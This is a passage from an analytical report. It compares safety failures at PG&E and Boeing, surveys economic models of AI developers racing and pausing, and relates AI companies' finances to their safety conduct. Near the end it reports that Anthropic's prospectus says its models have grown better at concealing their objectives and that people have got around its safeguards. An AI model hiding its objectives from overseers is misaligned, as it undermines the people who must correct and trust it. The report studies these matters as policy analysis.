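The staff also alleged that while PG&E cut safety budgets, it paid bonuses and dividends, bought back shares and spent money on its public image and ballot campaigns. *Presiding Officer's Decision* (Wetzell, 2014), the judge's ruling on the San Bruno case, records these allegations and finds 32 violations, many of them lasting for years, which amounted to 59,255 separate offences.

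The judges first proposed penalties of about $1.4 billion. Michael Picker, president of the California Public Utilities Commission, proposed a different package worth $1.6 billion. The Commission broke this down into a $300 million fine, $400 million in credits on customers' bills, $850 million of safety work paid for by shareholders and about $50 million of other safety measures. It imposed a $1.6 billion penalty in April 2015, and *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that none of the money would come from customers.

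The penalty equalled PG&E's entire earnings for 2014. Even so, Picker said PG&E was big enough to shrug off financial penalties, and he called for a review that might lead to its break-up (Knickmeyer, 2015, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*). In 2016 a federal jury also convicted PG&E of five pipeline-safety crimes and of obstructing the accident investigation, for which it was fined $3 million.

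### The Camp Fire and after

On 8 November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower, and a live power line came loose. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The court fined it about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed.

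The civil claims were much larger. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting to owe as much as $30 billion for the Camp Fire and earlier fires. Its shares had been worth about $25 billion in total just before the Camp Fire. The company left bankruptcy in 2020 after settling with victims, insurers and local governments for about $25.5 billion, partly in new shares.

When PG&E's five-year probation for the San Bruno conviction ended in January 2022, the supervising judge counted at least 31 wildfires that the company had started during it, which killed 113 people. PG&E has since set many of its lines to cut the power within a fraction of a second of a fault, and it reported about two-thirds fewer ignitions on those lines in 2022 than in earlier years. In 2019 California also created a $21 billion fund, half of it from customers, to help utilities pay future wildfire claims. The fund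 makes another bankruptcy less likely, but it also reduces what a careless utility's owners stand to lose.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

The fullest public account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and it is highly critical, but it draws on many internal records from Boeing and the aviation regulator, the FAA.

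In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. A month later, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told employees that the company would probably not put new engines on its 737, and would design a new small airliner for the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July 2011 American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing announced the re-engined 737, the MAX, the following month.

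One analyst estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Boeing could have afforded the $7 billion difference. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent about six times that amount, $43.1 billion, on buying back its own shares, and another $17.4 billion on dividends. But a new design would have taken longer, and Boeing's airline customers could order an A320neo immediately. A new design would not necessarily have been safer, either. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, an entirely new aircraft, in 2013 after two battery fires.

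The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

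### Cost and schedule on the 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented several decisions in which cost or schedule competed with safety:

- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money.
- In 2013 managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have meant that pilots needed training in a simulator.
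- The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.
- In 2018 a factory supervisor warned that schedule pressure was harming quality. The supervisor testified that when he compared Boeing with the military, which would have halted production, a manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization."

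Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training because airlines would have to pay for it. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed the training. The FAA officials who agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had just made the system more powerful.

The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of its checking. In a 2016 survey of them, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. One of these employees had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and that the pilot had called the results catastrophic. The response time assumed in federal guidelines was four seconds or less. Four Boeing employees knew of the test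 while representing the FAA, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had taken similar action.

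### The door plug and Boeing's position in 2026

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Factory workers had removed the bolts that secured the panel so that other repairs could be done, and had not put them back. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its workers well enough for them to follow its procedure for removing parts. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) calls the problems with this procedure "repetitive and systemic", and the FAA contributed to the accident by failing to make Boeing fix them. The NTSB's chair said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA,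 according to CBS News.

Boeing's finances were different at the time of this accident. It had lost money in each of the previous five years, and its debts had grown. Its market position was still secure, because Airbus had years of unfilled orders and airlines had no other supplier. The accident is therefore better evidence about secure firms in financial trouble than about rich ones. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention competition or a shortage of money.

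The FAA responded by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build, and has since allowed increases. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* describes Boeing's chief executive as cautious about raising output to 52 a month. On 20 October 2026 the FAA approved the 737-10, the largest MAX. According to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026), the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights.

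According to Boeing (2026), the 737 MAX 10 has an improved system for measuring angle of attack, the reading that misled MCAS. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the model's approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. In November Boeing cleared a regulatory hurdle for an additional 737 assembly line, but it must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line and speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

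### Which explanations fit

Competitive pressure plausibly explains Boeing's decisions about the MAX. Boeing changed its plans when American Airlines threatened to leave, and its wish to spare airlines the cost of pilot training influenced how it presented MCAS. Airbus faced the same competition, but its A320neo has had no crash that investigators blamed on a comparable flaw. Airbus did have the advantages of moving first and of an aircraft that sits higher off the ground, which leaves more room for large engines. Competition may have made Boeing hurry, but it did not force Boeing to rely on a single sensor. It also cannot explain PG&E's record, because PG&E had no rival.

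Both firms also had spare money and paid much of it to shareholders. William Lazonick, an economist cited by the House committee, argued that Boeing's payouts may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The payouts show that Boeing had the money, but not that it would otherwise have spent it on safety. Some of the missing precautions were also cheap. The MAX already had a second sensor, and Boeing later changed MCAS to use both.

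The quiet-life theory fits these firms less well, because it predicts comfortable managers who avoid hard decisions. Managers at both firms pursued savings aggressively, and Boeing gave the MAX's chief engineer a stock award for keeping to the schedule. Harry Stonecipher, a former Boeing president, said in 2004 that he had intended the company to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm." But PG&E's repeated failure to learn from its accidents looks like complacency, so the theory may explain part of its record.

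Limited liability may have influenced PG&E's approach to wildfires, since the claims exceeded the value of its shares. It is a poor explanation for the MAX crashes, because Boeing's shares were worth more than $200 billion before the first crash. By early 2020, the company put the cost of the crashes at almost $19 billion. US transport officials valued a life at roughly $11 million at the time, so the 346 deaths amount to a loss of $3.8 billion, about a fifth of what Boeing's owners lost.

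Boeing would have gained from more caution. If the 2,000 hours of cancelled tests would have cost $500 an hour, cancelling them saved $1 million. Running them would have been worth the money if it had lowered the chance of a $19 billion loss by just 1 in 19,000. Nobody knows whether those tests would have exposed the flaw in MCAS. But the theory that firms with valuable futures protect them depends on decision-makers recognising the danger, and at Boeing the warnings did not change the design.

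Investigators documented only one of these explanations, weak oversight, in both cases. California's inspectors checked PG&E's paperwork, and the FAA left much of its checking to Boeing's own staff. Weak oversight explains why the neglect lasted so long, but not why it began. A secure market position may itself weaken oversight, because a regulator cannot close the only gas network in a region without cutting off its customers. The FAA was able to ground the MAX, but did so only after 346 people had died.

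### Two firms chosen because they failed

PG&E and Boeing show that a secure market position is not enough to make a firm safe. They cannot show whether secure firms are more dangerous than others, because both were chosen for this comparison after having disasters. If 2 of every 100 secure firms had a disaster, compared with 6 of every 100 firms facing strong competition, the secure firms would be a third as likely to have one, but anyone looking for disasters among them would still find some.

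Comparisons between companies with the same market position also suggest that other factors affect safety. San Diego Gas & Electric has the same kind of monopoly as PG&E and the same state regulator. After its power lines started deadly fires in 2007, it invested heavily in weather stations and stronger equipment, and became known as a leader in fire prevention.

The previous generation of Boeing's 737 built up a very good safety record while Boeing and Airbus already dominated the market. Many former employees say that Boeing's priorities changed after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. But the merger also removed one of Boeing's last competitors in large airliners, so we cannot use Boeing's history to separate the effect of new management from that of weaker competition.

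## Economic models of a dominant AI developer's safety choices

AI developers have no long accident record like those of airlines or hospitals, so economists have studied their safety choices mainly with mathematical models. In most models of AI races, developers take more risks when they have more rivals, which suggests that a dominant developer would be more careful. In models of a single developer, however, it may still release a product too early or spend too little on safety. Hardly any of these models include the option for a leader to keep its advantage as profit, so they cannot be used to predict whether it would.

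### A lead as a budget for safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the race argument its best-known mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each developer has a capability, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. Precautions slow it down. The fastest developer wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Each developer also has a level of "enmity", which ranges from zero, where it doesn't care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

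Suppose the developers know one another's capabilities, and each unit of safety costs one unit of speed. Let *s* be the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, Δ its lead in capability and *e* the level of enmity. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. The second developer can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore overtakes the leader whenever

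*s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.6 gives 60%. Halving enmity doubles the maximum safety level for a given lead. In this model the leader uses its whole lead for safety, but only because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin and has no other use for the lead.

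*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the threat of a larger catastrophe has no effect on whether firms deploy first or wait. Every firm suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares the two options. The paper also describes work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing the risk. In Klein and Leffler's condition for an honest firm, this greater impatience would correspond to a higher interest rate, which makes future profits worth less.

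### More firms, or more resources for each firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

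In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, building AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. To see why, suppose a firm would gain $1 trillion from a safe victory and lose $3 trillion in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.7 × $1 trillion − 0.3 × $3 trillion, or −$0.2 trillion, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.3 × $3 trillion, or −$0.9 trillion, so the firm is better off trying to win.

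Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. A plausible reason for the gain in safety is that a firm with good prospects wants to survive to enjoy them, so it spends part of any extra money on safety. Of the race models' results, this is the closest to the theory that slack improves safety, and it suggests that slack helps only when rivals are few. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments might therefore combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

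### From 18 months to 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified a similar race. The model covers a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research, which makes AI more powerful. A fixed 5% goes to safety research. The rest serves customers, whose payments the model excludes from the lab's payoff.

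Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three labs. If they avoid a catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, which a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win.

Gan assumes that three competing labs finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that pace. The model adds a comparison with a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their combined payoff. Under this rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

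Competing labs go faster because each demands a large safety benefit before it will accept a delay. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With *N* labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab bears only 1/*N* of the hazard that its own speed creates. The second term reflects the chance to take the prize from the other labs. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 0.5, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

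| Arrangement | Hazard cut required per month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four competing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If *N* is 1, the formula reduces to the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. A monopolist would therefore also take 69 months and use less than a thousandth of its computing power to advance its AI. This very slow pace depends heavily on the assumptions that the discount rate is only 3% a year and that the lab loses no revenue by slowing down, as it would if customers paid more for better AI.

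The effect of adding labs also depends on how their risks combine. The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, so each extra lab shrinks the others' shares of it. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs and weakens slightly with four. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

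The assumed level of danger also matters. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule cuts it to about 4%, and the hazard cut that three competing labs require falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Competition still makes the labs move faster, but slowing them down would prevent much less harm.

A single cautious lab achieves fairly little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down, and every firm can end up better off.

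Better safety methods also lead the labs in Gan's model to speed up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. A lab that is good at safety may therefore use part of that advantage to go faster.

These results concern the number of competitors. The model does not show what a lab would do if it were well ahead, because the labs are identical and choose their pace once.

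### When a leader pauses

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other and can change their development speed at any time, from zero to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparation, rises at a steady rate that neither firm can influence. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller percentage.

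Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. The threshold rises at half the maximum speed, and the risk of disaster is the same at any point above it. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, staying level with the threshold. If both race, each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than if both pace. If only one races, its profits grow 10 points faster. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the annual risk of disaster:

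- Below 5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would rather race even if its rival then raced too.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may both race or both pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, a leader's choice depends on what it expects after its rival catches up. If it expects both of them to slow down then, it can slow down now and wait. If it expects the rival to keep racing, waiting gives a short period of safety but loses the lead. The choice can be close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing is worth only about 1.5% more to the leader than slowing down.

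Whether the leader pauses also depends on how far it is above the threshold. A leader slightly above it may pause until its rival catches up or the threshold rises to its level, or may race a little further before pausing. A leader far above it never pauses, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while its existing AI remained dangerous. A lead over a rival therefore helps only if the leader is not also too far ahead of safety research.

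Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's progress only when a product comes out, a firm can race unnoticed until its next release. With a six-month delay and the speeds above, it would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival could react. In the middle range, pacing can then last only if the delay is short. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems could shorten the delay.

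Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse a monopolist, but their profit formula implies that one would race at any risk below 10%, because with no rival it would get the full 10 points of extra growth from racing. Two competitors might manage to pace at a risk of 7%, because they know that if both raced, each would cancel part of the other's gain. This assumes that better AI raises a monopolist's profits as fast as a competitor's, but a monopolist that already serves most customers might gain less.

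### An experiment with people in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After a minimum of five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

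The data supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

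The result for race position is only just significant at the 5% level, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. It also depends on the player's recent behavior, with no sign that a bigger lead encouraged caution in someone who had just chosen Unsafe against a cautious opponent. The researchers found this pattern after their predictions failed, which makes it more likely to be due to chance, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

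The game also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the results cannot show whether leaders take more care when other people would be harmed.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The model favours players who always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, and players who start with Safe and then respond to what their opponent does when it is 90%. But the version that best fits the experiment includes a lot of random behaviour.

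### A monopolist can release too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a firm that has no rivals and must decide what to do with a new AI product that may be unsafe. The firm can release the product immediately, test it for one period and release it if the test finds no problem, or abandon it. The test misses some unsafe products, but release always reveals whether the product is safe. A safe product stays on the market, while an unsafe one causes harm once before the firm withdraws it.

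The firm's timing suits society only if

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*.

*D* is the total harm from an unsafe product, and *L* is the firm's liability, the part of that harm it pays for. *B* is the firm's profit per period from a safe product, and *C* is the consumer surplus, the product's value to customers beyond the price they pay. Ignoring the harm it does not pay for makes the firm too eager to release, while ignoring the benefit to customers makes it too reluctant. These errors cancel out when the two ratios are equal. The firm is too quick to release if the ratio on the left is larger, and too cautious if it is smaller.

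For example, suppose the profit is $1 billion per period, the consumer surplus $3 billion, the liability $10 billion and the total harm $50 billion. Uncompensated harm is then 4 times the liability, and consumer surplus is 3 times the profit. Suppose also that the product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the test catches 80% of unsafe products, and both periods count equally. The table shows the expected value of each choice in billions of dollars.

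| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| For the firm | 0.9 × 2 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.7 |
| For society | 0.9 × 2 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 2.6 |

The firm releases the product now, although society would be $0.4 billion better off if it tested first. Courts could correct this by raising the liability to $12.5 billion, which would make both ratios 3. The firm would then expect $0.65 billion from testing first and $0.55 billion from releasing now, so it would test. Courts could not correct the incentive in this way for the worst disasters. With these ratios, a catastrophe that did $100 trillion of harm would require a liability of $25 trillion, more than any company is worth.

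More market power makes the problem worse in this example. Suppose the firm can raise its prices enough to turn $1 billion of consumer surplus into profit without losing customers. The total benefits and harms to society do not change, but the firm now expects $2.6 billion from releasing at once and $1.6 billion from testing first, so its advantage from releasing early grows from $0.1 billion to $1 billion. It would now test first only if its liability exceeded $22.5 billion.

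This seems to contradict the argument that firms protect valuable future profits. The two are consistent because the firm in this model has no other business to lose, and an unsafe product would never have earned it any future profits. If a disaster would also ruin a developer's existing products, the developer has more to lose, which has the same effect as a higher liability. So although market power over a new product makes a firm more impatient, the firm should be more cautious if it also has market power over existing products.

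Choi and colleagues then add a second firm and find that competition can lead firms to release a product untested when a monopolist would test it first. Suppose tests are perfect, so the two firms would do best collectively if both tested first. Releasing an untested product loses an expected $100 million in the first period, but a firm that releases before its rival keeps a larger share of the market afterwards. If this advantage is worth $130 million, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had tested.

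If the advantage is worth only $70 million, a firm that releases early alone loses $30 million. But if its rival releases early, the firm gains $20 million by doing the same, because the two split the first-period loss. The firms may then both wait or both release early, and fear of missing out can be enough to make them release early.

Competition can also delay a release. If the two products are similar and tests are unreliable, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release. This can leave both products unreleased even when the firms would jointly gain from trying them.

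### When customers pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The analysis covers ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice to a traveller, and excludes catastrophes. The businesses bear the cost of these errors, so the provider benefits from preventing them only because it can charge more for a safer model.

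A dominant AI provider may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the gain. Suppose $1.2 million of safety work would save ten businesses $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the provider can capture half of those savings through higher fees, it would earn $1 million from work that costs $1.2 million, so it does not do the work. The businesses would be better off if they together paid the provider a little more, but each negotiates its own fee.

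Market power helps in this case, because a provider with enough bargaining power to capture 70% of the savings would earn $1.4 million and do the work. In the monopoly model of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, the firm gains more from selling sooner when profits are higher, and much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the price. A dominant provider might therefore invest heavily in preventing errors that annoy its customers while neglecting dangers to everyone else.

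Competition among the businesses has mixed effects on safety. A business with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But a business with more competitors sells less, so it gains less from making its chatbot safer.

### Whether a leader can keep the money

A firm with a secure lead could use its advantage to improve safety or to move faster. It could instead pay its owners more or let its managers work less hard. The table shows whether the owners can take the advantage as profit in each model.

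| Model | What a firm chooses | Can it take its advantage as profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | How much speed to give up for safety | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | No |
| Gan | How much computing power goes to capability research | No, because payments from customers do not count |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | Partly: profits continue during a pause, but pausing always lets safety catch up |
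| Choi and colleagues | When to release a product | Partly: it earns profits, but has no safety budget to cut |
| Tsoy | How much to invest in safety | Yes, but it has no race to win |

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator chooses the split to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting delays and the loss of services to customers. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The result shows how much a lab could reduce the risk by serving its customers less, but gives no reason to expect that its owners would choose to do so.

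All of these models also assume that firms pursue a single goal, usually their owners' profit. None includes managers who avoid difficult decisions or spend the firm's money on favourite projects.

Leaving out the option to keep the money matters most for the conclusion that a dominant developer would be careful. Suppose a leader is so far ahead that more speed is worth nothing to it, and it has $1 billion left to spend. Spending that money on safety would reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points. The disaster would cost the owners $1 trillion and do $10 trillion of harm in total. If the money can go only to speed or safety, the leader spends it on safety and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. If the owners can keep the $1 billion instead, they will, because the safety work would save them only $0.5 billion in expected losses.

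## How AI companies' finances and market positions compare with their safety conduct

No AI developer had a secure lead in late 2026, so nobody could observe how a developer would use one. The leading companies differed greatly in wealth, but the richest were not the most careful by the available measures, which are poor. The companies' most expensive known precautions followed embarrassing incidents or alarming test results, when none of them was obviously short of money.

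### A lead of weeks or months

The company with the top-ranked AI model can change within a month. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, published on 18 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its index. Three weeks earlier, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on the same index, although only selected users could try it.

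Other developers are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If those estimates are right and rivals keep their pace, then three months after a leader stopped work, customers could download a model as good as its own. Developers also have unreleased models, so one of them could be further ahead than outsiders can tell.

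Market power looks weak too. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slow growth partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. Anthropic tells investors that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

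### Profits, investors and promises to pay

Google and Meta pay for AI out of profits from other businesses, mainly advertising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had an operating margin of about 32% in 2025, and Meta about 41%. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google's profits and strong position in search have not given it a secure lead in AI.

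OpenAI and Anthropic have grown mainly on investors' money. Anthropic has begun to make an operating profit. Its adjusted margin was 11% in the third quarter, but that figure leaves out some costs and is not strictly comparable with Google's. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion left. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering came to about $81 billion and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

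A company with that much cash can afford any safety work it wants today. But Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $750 billion, or 11 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its revenue growing, and they work much like debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw linked to more workplace injuries.

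The share price creates a similar pressure. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, more than 230 times its adjusted operating profit, which was running at about $7.4 billion a year. Nearly all of the company's value therefore lies in profits they expect later. According to the franchise-value argument, owners with so much to lose should be careful, but these owners would also lose a great deal if Anthropic fell behind. Suppose a delay for more testing would lower the chance of a company-destroying disaster by one percentage point but raise the chance of falling permanently behind by three points, and that falling behind would halve the company's value. The delay would save the owners $17.5 billion in expected losses and cost them about $26 billion, so they would not want it.

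The banks and airlines behind the franchise-value evidence mostly had valuable market positions that they could keep by carrying on as before. An airline does not lose half its value because a competitor buys a better aircraft a few months earlier. Anthropic's position, however, depends on continued progress. On Mowshowitz's reading of its investor prospectus, the company plans to have AI improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails.

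### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its prospectus to risks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also says its models perform a growing share of its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives. Mills adds a warning that the models' abilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures.

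These passages are weak evidence about how much Anthropic spends on safety. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and a careless company could list the same risks as a careful one. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers what AI could cost shareholders but leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else.

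Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to put safety before profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, which makes a hostile takeover practically impossible. The same is true at Google and Meta, whose founders also control the vote. This freedom does not necessarily lead to safety, since managers in the studies of takeover laws used theirs to avoid upheaval.

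Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund for good causes other than safety, such as donations and help for workers who lose out to AI. Those shares were worth almost $90 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. The company keeps its safety research in-house because that research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. Spending on such research is easier to defend in a bad year, but it is unclear how much Anthropic would spend on precautions that bring in no money.

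### Counting papers, computing power and grades

No company publishes an audited safety budget, so outsiders have tried cruder measures. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify each title as safety work or not. The share of safety work fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, which published a great deal on applications.

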